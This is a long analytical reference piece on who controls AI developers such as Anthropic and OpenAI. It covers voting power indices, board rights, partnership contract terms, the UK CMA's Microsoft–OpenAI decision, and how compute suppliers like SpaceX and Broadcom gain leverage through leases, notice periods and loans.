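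Anthropic's public shareholders are in the same position. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which is enough to decide any ordinary general vote without anyone else's support. The other 49.9% can't change the result, so Amodei's proxies have no more effect in such a vote than a pension fund's holding.

A higher threshold changes this. Suppose a decision needed two-thirds of the general vote, and two other blocs held 30% and 19.9%. The founders could still block anything, but they would need one of the two blocs to pass anything. They would be critical in all three winning groups, and each other bloc in one, so the Banzhaf index would give the founders 60% of the power and the other blocs 20% each, despite their different sizes. (The Shapley–Shubik index would give the founders two-thirds.) This is why the size of the supermajority mattered so much to the trust's critics.

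### A separate index for each decision

It is tempting to add the trust's four board seats to the founders' 50.1% and ask who has more control overall. Popular AI rightly warns against treating the two as shares of one vote. The founders decide shareholder resolutions but cannot elect a majority of the board. The trust elects a majority of the board but has no vote on shareholder resolutions. An index is meaningful only for a particular decision under a particular rule, so Anthropic needs several:

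| Decision | What it takes | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder resolution, or election of the three other directors | Majority of the general vote | Founders 100% |
| The same, with the founders deadlocked | Majority of Class A votes | Class A holders 100% between them |
| Election of the trust's directors | The trust's choice, with a further approval for one seat | Trust 100% for three seats |
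| Board resolution | Majority of the seven directors | About 14% for each director |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Founders 50%, employees 50% |

The row for overruling the trust is based on the assumption that nobody else has to agree. If two parties must both consent, neither can win without the other, so they split the power evenly even if one has far more stock.

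Deadlocks among the founders show how much depends on small rules. If one founder left and the other six split three against three, the public Class A shareholders would decide. If those shareholders voted as a bloc, they would have exactly as much power as a seventh founder. When all seven founders vote yes or no, they can't tie, so the public has no power.

Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by the trust, resigned from the board in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, which in effect gave him a second vote. On a full board of seven, each director has 14% of the voting power. With the seat vacant, Amodei had 33% by both indices and each other director had 13%. If the two groups had voted as blocs,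 the resignation would have taken the trust's side from winning every vote to losing every vote. The trustees had the right to a majority during those months but hadn't used it.

Loops also describes an earlier version of the charter under which certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. On a seven-member board like today's, the trust's four directors would have been a 57% majority, too small to approve those matters on their own.

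Executives usually decide on training runs and model releases, and none of these votes directly concerns those decisions. The board's main power over such decisions is to dismiss the chief executive, so the index for that vote is the most useful one for finding out who could stop a dangerous project. The trust's four directors can dismiss him if all four are in place and agree.

### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

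The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, which gives it more formal power over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. The Foundation held only about 26% of the equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, about the same as Microsoft, but an index of power to elect the board would give the Foundation 100% and Microsoft nothing. The Foundation is less of an outside check than this suggests, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the restructuring. Its rights may not be permanent either. A critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who had approved the structure to accept changes if it made shares hard to sell at a good price.

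Control is simpler at Meta and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the broker Webull, because some of his shares carry extra votes. He can elect the whole board, and no trust or nonprofit chooses any part of it. Elon Musk also has significant voting power at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, through its two classes of stock. At both companies, whether the founder has more than half the votes matters far more than the size of his majority, because 60% gives Zuckerberg no more power in an ordinary vote than 50.1% would.

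Anthropic's founders hold a similar majority, but they hold it jointly, and it doesn't let them choose most of the board. No single founder can direct the Class F share, so a chief executive who wants to use it has to persuade at least three of the other founders. That requirement does little to limit him if they usually follow his lead.

Investors have fought founder control for years but still buy shares in the companies that have it. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. Founders of the most promising companies may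 simply be in the best position to insist on control, so these returns don't show that founder control improves a company.

### What votes cannot show

Voting power indices treat every combination of voters as equally likely, but friendships, debts and reputations affect how people vote. The indices count Dario and Daniela Amodei as two independent members of the board and of the founders' company, though they are siblings who started a business together and are unlikely to vote independently. Directors also depend on executives for most of what they know about the models, so on Aghion and Tirole's reasoning even a trust-appointed majority will often defer to management.

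Contracts give power to companies that have no general vote. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic stock privately in November already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their stock carries no general vote, but Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

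A majority can also be unable to use its votes. Nobody outside OpenAI's board had a vote on Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, so the employees and investors who opposed it would have scored zero on either index. Yet a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors reversed the dismissal within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

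## Which contract terms give a partner power over a developer?

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2024 without appointing a director. Most of its power came from contracts that determined where OpenAI got its compute, where its models ran and who else could use its technology. A partner can get such terms because the developer needs its money or computing hardware, and some of these terms give the partner more say over the business than a board seat would.

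Companies rarely publish these contracts, so the best evidence comes from authorities that can demand to see them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff learned from submissions up to September 2024. The staff had to protect the companies' secrets, so they often attribute a clause to "at least one" partnership without saying which.

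### Vetoes, exclusivity and first refusal

A consent right lets a partner block a specified decision by withholding its agreement. Investors commonly hold these rights over events that could destroy the value of their investment, such as a sale of the company or an issue of shares that rank ahead of theirs. Consent rights over a developer's commercial deals are more intrusive because they apply to ordinary business. The holder can also demand something in return for its consent, so even a narrow veto can give it power over matters that the clause doesn't mention. For example, a partner with a veto over a restructuring might agree to it only in exchange for a longer licence.

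Consultation rights are weaker. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one that gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The developer can ignore the advice, but advance notice gives the partner time to use any stronger rights it has.

An exclusivity clause stops a developer from buying a service, or selling its own, anywhere else. A developer that may rent compute from only one supplier has to wait if that supplier runs short. Related clauses can restrict the release of a model. At least one developer in the FTC study could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better version for its own customers. The partner could in principle have delayed a release by being slow to prepare its systems, though this would have delayed its own sales too.

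Anthropic has more freedom over where it sells. In a funding announcement published by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), the company called Amazon Web Services its "primary cloud provider and training partner", but it also offered Claude on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

A right of first refusal falls between exclusivity and an open market. The developer must offer new business to its partner first, and can go elsewhere only for what the partner declines. The partner therefore hears about each project before its rivals do. Those rivals may put less effort into a bid if they expect the partner to take the work.

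### Licences and information

A licence lets a partner use the developer's intellectual property, which can include its models, code and training methods. If the licence is exclusive, the developer can't grant the same rights to anyone else. A broad licence also makes it harder for a developer to threaten to leave. In November 2023, while Altman's future at OpenAI was in doubt, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft had the people, compute and data to do so. He had reason to reassure customers, but he was right to mention more than the rights, because a licence is worth much less to a partner that lacks the staff or machines to use it.

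Information rights help a partner judge when to use its other rights, though they don't let it block anything themselves. A partner that sees a developer's accounts knows when the developer is short of money or chips. The FTC's staff found that one cloud company received weekly revenue trends from its developer. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure would need. At least one partnership let the two companies place employees in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

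All three cloud companies also build AI models that may compete with the developers' models, so a developer may be teaching a rival. That could weaken the developer's position when the contract comes up for renewal, because the cloud company would need the developer less.

### Money with conditions

Cloud companies have often invested in a developer on the understanding that it will spend much of the money on their services. The FTC staff called this "circular spending". At the time of their study, according to press reports, Anthropic had committed to spend $4 billion or more with AWS. By October 2026 the commitment was at least $110 billion, to be spent by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

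A spending commitment leaves a developer less money to spend with other suppliers, even though it doesn't forbid using them. Moving to another cloud is also slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. The supplier can face less risk than the developer. One cloud company wrote that if its developer defaulted, it could resell the machines or use them itself.

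The evidence on slow moves comes from a chapter about possible effects on competition, which two FTC commissioners opposed. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report because it shed light on the partnerships. But he wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry, and he advised readers to skip that chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". His criticism is fair for the predictions, which the staff themselves hedged heavily. It has little bearing on the descriptions of contract terms, which he thought valuable and which appear in a different chapter.

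Milestone funding is money that a partner releases only when the developer meets agreed targets. The exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus contain two versions. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, as Rijo reports, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the number of units, so outsiders can't tell how hard the milestones are to reach.

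Revenue targets can put pressure on a developer's safety decisions without anyone giving an instruction. Suppose a partner has promised $5 billion once a developer's annual revenue reaches $60 billion. The developer is just short of that figure when its safety staff ask to delay a new model by three months. The delay would cost it three months of the model's sales and perhaps the $5 billion as well. The pressure is weaker if the developer can get money elsewhere, and Anthropic's stock market listing has given it more funding options.

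The partners may also affect whether Anthropic meets its targets. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If those sales count towards Google's targets, Google's sales effort affects whether its funding falls due. Amazon would have even more influence if its milestones count capacity it delivers itself, because a late data centre could then delay both the chips and the funding.

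Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock at the price of the public offering. Any purchase would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). If that facility is the one with revenue targets, buying the stock would replace conditional funding with money Anthropic could keep regardless of its sales.

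Termination clauses determine how long a partner is bound to a contract. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, agreed to supply it with compute until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which capefearadvisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX is therefore committed to about three months of supply at any time, worth about $3.75 billion. Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to take nine months. Anthropic can also leave if it finds cheaper compute, but if SpaceX cancelled, replacing that much compute in three months could be difficult.

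### What Microsoft got from OpenAI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has included nearly all of these clauses. It began in July 2019 with an investment of $1 billion. The companies replaced their agreements in March 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK authority's decision on the partnership, gives the main terms of the 2023 agreements, which were due to run until 2030:

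- *Governance.* Microsoft could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly ordinary investor protections. A company wholly owned by OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business.
- *Compute.* Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy them.
- *Technology.* Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The licence excluded certain technology, including some related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.
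- *Money.* Each company paid the other a share of some revenue. Microsoft's profit from its investment was capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

OpenAI kept the power to initiate. It chose which models to develop and what research to pursue.

The earlier agreements had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did. The FTC staff noted that the investor Reid Hoffman nevertheless sat on both Microsoft's board and the nonprofit's for more than three years, an overlap that checking only appointment rights would not have revealed.

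The exclusion for AGI was potentially OpenAI's strongest protection, because it covered the technology that both companies expected to be worth the most. Its strength depended on how the contract defined AGI and who decided whether OpenAI had built it. A developer that could decide this alone could deny its partner the technology just as it became most valuable, while a partner with a say could delay the decision.

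### The UK inquiry

The CMA opened its inquiry on December 8, 2023, seventeen days after OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman with Microsoft's support. It already believed that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the inquiry. The CMA had to decide whether that influence had grown into de facto control. It examined three possible sources of control, using the companies' contracts and internal documents.

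Microsoft's investment gave it few formal rights, but the documents showed that the two companies' senior managers were in regular contact and that Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. In autumn 2024, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor protections as leverage over OpenAI's planned restructuring. The CMA thought this was consistent with a high degree of influence.

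Microsoft's position as a funder was weakening by then. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged $4.4 billion in bank credit. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. Microsoft also gave up the non-voting observer seat it had gained in December 2023. The CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return.

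Compute gave Microsoft a more direct way to pressure OpenAI. OpenAI's needs were growing quickly, and for years it could not rent capacity elsewhere. The CMA found that this dependence had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would keep only a right of first refusal over most new capacity. It also allowed OpenAI to obtain extra capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only compute supplier for OpenAI's API. Even after these changes, the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

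The third source was Microsoft's licence and its consent rights over OpenAI's commercial activities. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's API. OpenAI also discussed putting ChatGPT features on Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let that deal proceed. The published decision omits too much to show whether Microsoft vetoed the first deal, but OpenAI evidently did not treat such partnerships as its decision alone.

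OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of Microsoft using that hold. By then OpenAI was seeking changes to the partnership, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power, but its earlier denial may have served its interests just as well. The internal documents are better evidence than either statement because the companies wrote them for their own use.

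On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but no de facto control. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, obtaining compute elsewhere and pursuing business with other companies. Since Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA had no jurisdiction to review the partnership. It published the full decision on April 15.

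### Did the late changes decide the case?

The CMA relied "particularly" on changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had announced them only six weeks before the decision, after both companies had known about the inquiry for more than a year. The companies may have wanted to influence the result, though OpenAI's need for compute also gave them a good commercial reason for the changes.

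OpenAI could obtain extra capacity from other suppliers because Microsoft granted waivers. Such deals are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a developer that needs its partner's permission to use another supplier still depends on that partner, even if it gets the permission.

The CMA found that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control, and concluded that there had been no change of control. But the decision doesn't rule out that Microsoft gained de facto control in 2023 and lost it by early 2025. It describes the partnership in its latest form, and a company can change that form during a long inquiry.

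But some older evidence supports the CMA. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal, and would probably have given more to a company that determined OpenAI's policy. In August 2023 OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft described as aimed at its existing business customers. After the inquiry ended, the companies also loosened their terms twice instead of restoring the old ones. The CMA's finding was probably right for March 2025, but is somewhat less certain for the period before.

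The test for de facto control is about commercial policy, so for anyone worried about dangerous AI, the January 2025 changes mattered more than the CMA's final finding. They let OpenAI train on other companies' machines, which weakened Microsoft's ability to obstruct a training run. They reduced Microsoft's power over releases much less, because OpenAI still could not offer its API from another company's cloud.

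### The terms now in force

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute. OpenAI planned to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

The remaining exclusivity soon caused friction. OpenAI announced plans to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced another amendment. Its terms are the latest that either company has made public:

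| | 2023 agreements | At the UK decision, March 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on most new capacity | No first refusal; Microsoft is the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sale of models | Hosted only on Azure | API only on Azure | Any cloud, but products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, except for AGI and some other technology | The same | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
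| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's stake | Capped share of profits | Capped share of profits | About 27% at the October 2025 restructuring |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the amendment had removed the AGI clause. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed, but more cautiously, since as recently as February the companies had said that their definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Both rely on a promise that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase covers only the payments, but the announcement also gives the licence a fixed end date and mentions no exception for AGI. On these terms, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights early by announcing that it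 had reached AGI.

Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI off other clouds or stop it from licensing its technology to others. It still has some influence over releases, because OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, both conditions must hold, so if Microsoft wanted to support a product but couldn't yet, it could make customers on other clouds wait. The companies have not published the full clause, which may well set a time limit.

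Microsoft's 27% stake gives it a large claim on OpenAI's profits, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. Under the UK test, Microsoft would probably still have material influence because of its stake, its licence and its role as the main cloud provider. It would be much harder to argue that Microsoft had de facto control.

Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft could still put pressure on OpenAI by delaying new capacity, but it would put that revenue at risk.

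## When does a compute supplier gain control over its customer?

A compute supplier gains control over a developer when it can take away machines that the developer cannot quickly replace, and lose little by doing so. Microsoft would risk about a tenth of its revenue by falling out with OpenAI, but a supplier with other buyers waiting might lose almost nothing.

Developers face this risk because they own little of the hardware they use. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Cloud companies, landlords and firms that lease out chips own most of the rest, so a list of chip owners gives a poor picture of who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates the computing power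 that five leading developers rent or use. It also puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips called GPUs. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom's help, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. A designer can refuse to sell new chips to a developer or its cloud provider, or can serve other buyers first. Chips already in a data centre keep working, so a refusal affects a developer's expansion more than its current work. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so losing an order might not affect the company for a year.

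Most chip designers don't manufacture their own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and it could delay a designer's chips by giving the production slots to another customer. AI developers usually have no contract with the manufacturer, so they would have no claim against it. Governments can also use export controls to block chip sales.

A company that exists only to own the chips now often sits between the chip designer and the data centre. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes one that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI describes another deal, in which investors lent $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic on a five-year lease. Such a company has little power over its customer while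 the lease payments are made, but it gains a good deal if the customer defaults.

The company that operates the machines can act fastest. It could lock a customer out within minutes, and only the contract, the risk of a lawsuit and its reputation hold it back. Whoever controls the electricity can act just as fast. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to make SpaceX turn off the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre, because SpaceX allegedly lacked the permits to run them (TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*). Anthropic rents chips there and could have lost capacity because of a dispute over another company's permits.

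Companies near the start of the compute supply chain are the hardest to replace, but their actions take the longest to harm a developer. A cloud owner can harm a developer immediately, though the developer may be able to rent compute elsewhere.

### A measure of dependence

A developer's dependence on a supplier comes down largely to the supplier's share of its computing capacity, the notice the supplier must give before withdrawing, and the time the developer would need to replace what it lost. No standard index combines these numbers. A simple one, devised for this reference, is:

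dependence = share × (months to replace − months of notice)

Suppose a supplier provides 30% of a developer's capacity and can withdraw it on 3 months' notice, and the developer would need 12 months to replace it. The developer would be without 30% of its capacity for 9 months, which is equivalent to losing all of its capacity for 2.7 months. If the notice period is longer than the replacement time, dependence is zero.

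The measure leaves out a great deal. It counts losing 30% of compute for nine months the same as losing 90% for three, though the larger loss could ruin the company. It also counts all chips equally, though chips in the middle of a large training run may matter far more than the same number spread over several sites. Two suppliers may rely on the same chip designer, so a developer could lose both at once. A supplier may also act without notice, by breaking the contract and paying damages or by delivering new capacity late.

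### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments run from $417 billion to $895 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026, in Fortune) reported that the company signed $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025. That date seems wrong, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, by Global Data Center Hub's figures. Anthropic more likely signed the $417 billion of deals after that date, since companies report large later deals alongside their year-end accounts. The total seems to include both purchases and leases. The $567 billion in the title includes up to another $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an amount Anthropic had only estimated.

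By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to about $265.6 billion and the unstarted leases to $321.4 billion. Anthropic then added roughly $245 billion, bringing the total to about $832 billion. This is close to the "roughly $800b" that Mowshowitz gave in October, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap. The best figure to use is the total Anthropic published on November 2, about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

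The total is a poor guide to any one supplier's power, because it adds up payments that stretch over as much as 20 years. But it shows how hard it would be for Anthropic to stop selling. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and at that rate it would need 13 years of sales to cover the total. A long pause in releases would be expensive even if no supplier objected.

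Anthropic's growth makes the burden lighter than this suggests. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its compute costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic also pays the large cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. Once the capacity is delivered, Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines.

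### Anthropic's main suppliers

The table below lists Anthropic's commitments to its five main suppliers. The Broadcom figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The last column comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of each contract's yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Easiest way to apply pressure | Builds rival models? | Contract as share of supplier's revenue |
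|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Slow delivery | Yes | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Slow delivery | Yes | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Slow delivery | Yes | 2.1% |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of leases | Late chips; terms after a default | No | 39% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Yes, through xAI | 63% |

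Google, Amazon and Microsoft have multi-year contracts with Anthropic, so they are unlikely to withdraw suddenly. If one of them supplied 20% of Anthropic's capacity and had to give a year's notice (both figures are invented), Anthropic's dependence on it would be at most 1.2 months, even if replacing it took 18 months. Delay is a more realistic danger. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

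Broadcom has little control over the compute Anthropic leases today, because the main deliveries begin in 2027. From then on, Anthropic is to get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom (CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). If those chips came late, Anthropic would be short of capacity it had planned to use.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that other companies build and operate for it. This gives it more say over what runs where, but it still owns neither the buildings nor most of the chips. It would also depend more on Broadcom and on the data centres' owners.

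### The 90-day clause

SpaceX is the supplier that could leave Anthropic soonest. Their original deal, at $1.25 billion a month, has a 90-day notice clause that is still in force, but other terms have changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX's final prospectus ruled out termination during the first three months. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic can't lose any of this capacity through the clause before about April 2027.

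SpaceX probably received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's accounts show about $5.03 billion in revenue that quarter from "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic's accounts show $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, and the two figures are so close that nearly all of that money probably went to SpaceX. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in total, according to Epoch AI.

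Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under longer contracts, so SpaceX's share of the computing power was smaller than its share of the spending. SpaceX provided about 40% of the capacity if its compute cost 50% more, and a third if it cost twice as much. Its share may have risen since, because the full monthly fee comes to $9.3 billion a quarter.

With a share between a third and a half, 3 months' notice and a replacement time of 12 to 18 months, Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX would be between 3 and 7.5 months of total capacity. The replacement time is the weakest part of this estimate because it is the lead time for planned purchases, and Anthropic has sometimes found compute much faster. It announced the SpaceX deal, for more than 300 megawatts of capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre, on May 6, and SpaceX began supplying it that month.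 SpaceX could spare the data centre because mismatched chips and slow links to its other sites had made it hard to use for Grok, xAI's model, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If another company had a similar cluster idle, Anthropic might replace SpaceX within the notice period and lose no capacity. But it could hardly count on finding one in what it calls a "compute-constrained environment".

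PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate predates the October terms, so the cost is probably higher now. PitchBook also assumed that Anthropic could find replacement compute.

SpaceX has reasons to want the machines back. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). In the passage of its filing that Willison quotes, SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the sites it rents to Anthropic. It also disclosed that it needed far more AI chips than it could get, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. So far, however, the two companies have signed for more capacity and a longer period without notice.

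### Broadcom's loans

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it some of the rent. One five-year lease of TPU capacity will cost Anthropic $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. Anthropic had not expected to issue any before its stock market listing, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report.

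The notes cover only the fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom each quarter under the lease, so Anthropic never receives cash to spend elsewhere. Rijo found in the contract that a note normally carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period". Each quarter Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. Over three years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and about $1.47 billion at the higher one. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom a part-owner.

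This arrangement helps Anthropic while business is good, because it can use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but it could become dangerous if Anthropic got into difficulty. Some kinds of default could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. In a crisis, Broadcom could demand its money or agree to wait in return for concessions, which could extend well beyond the lease. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to compute.

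Broadcom would also suffer badly from a default. It backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in debt that Epoch AI describes. In the $63 billion deal, it has promised the lenders first in line for repayment some protection if the chips are worth too little. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that other companies also have several roles in the chip-leasing arrangements. Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, while the investment firm Apollo sponsors the company that owns the chips, takes the first losses and buys some of the safer debt. These companies have so much money at stake that they would probably rather renegotiate than take the chips away, but they could ask for more say over the customer's business when they do.

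### Who needs whom?

A supplier that relies on one customer for much of its income may be reluctant to threaten it. This is the best argument against treating SpaceX as having power over Anthropic, since Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth about 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

The 63% figure overstates SpaceX's reliance on Anthropic because it compares the full fee with revenue that does not yet include it. In the third quarter, Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. If Anthropic's payments rose to $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would account for about 49%.

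Even 49% would be a great deal to lose if SpaceX could not find another tenant. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if Anthropic left, it would "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX was arguing at the time that it did not have to publish its contracts with Anthropic, so it had a reason to play down their importance. But Google already rents compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and Musk says Google wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

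A supplier's dependence on a customer can be measured the same way, by multiplying the customer's share of the supplier's revenue by the number of months beyond the notice period that the supplier would need to find a new customer. If SpaceX could rent its machines to someone else within 90 days at a similar price, its dependence on Anthropic would be zero, whatever Anthropic's share of its revenue. A customer's size therefore gives it little protection during a chip shortage. In a glut, a 90-day notice would be a greater risk to SpaceX than to Anthropic.

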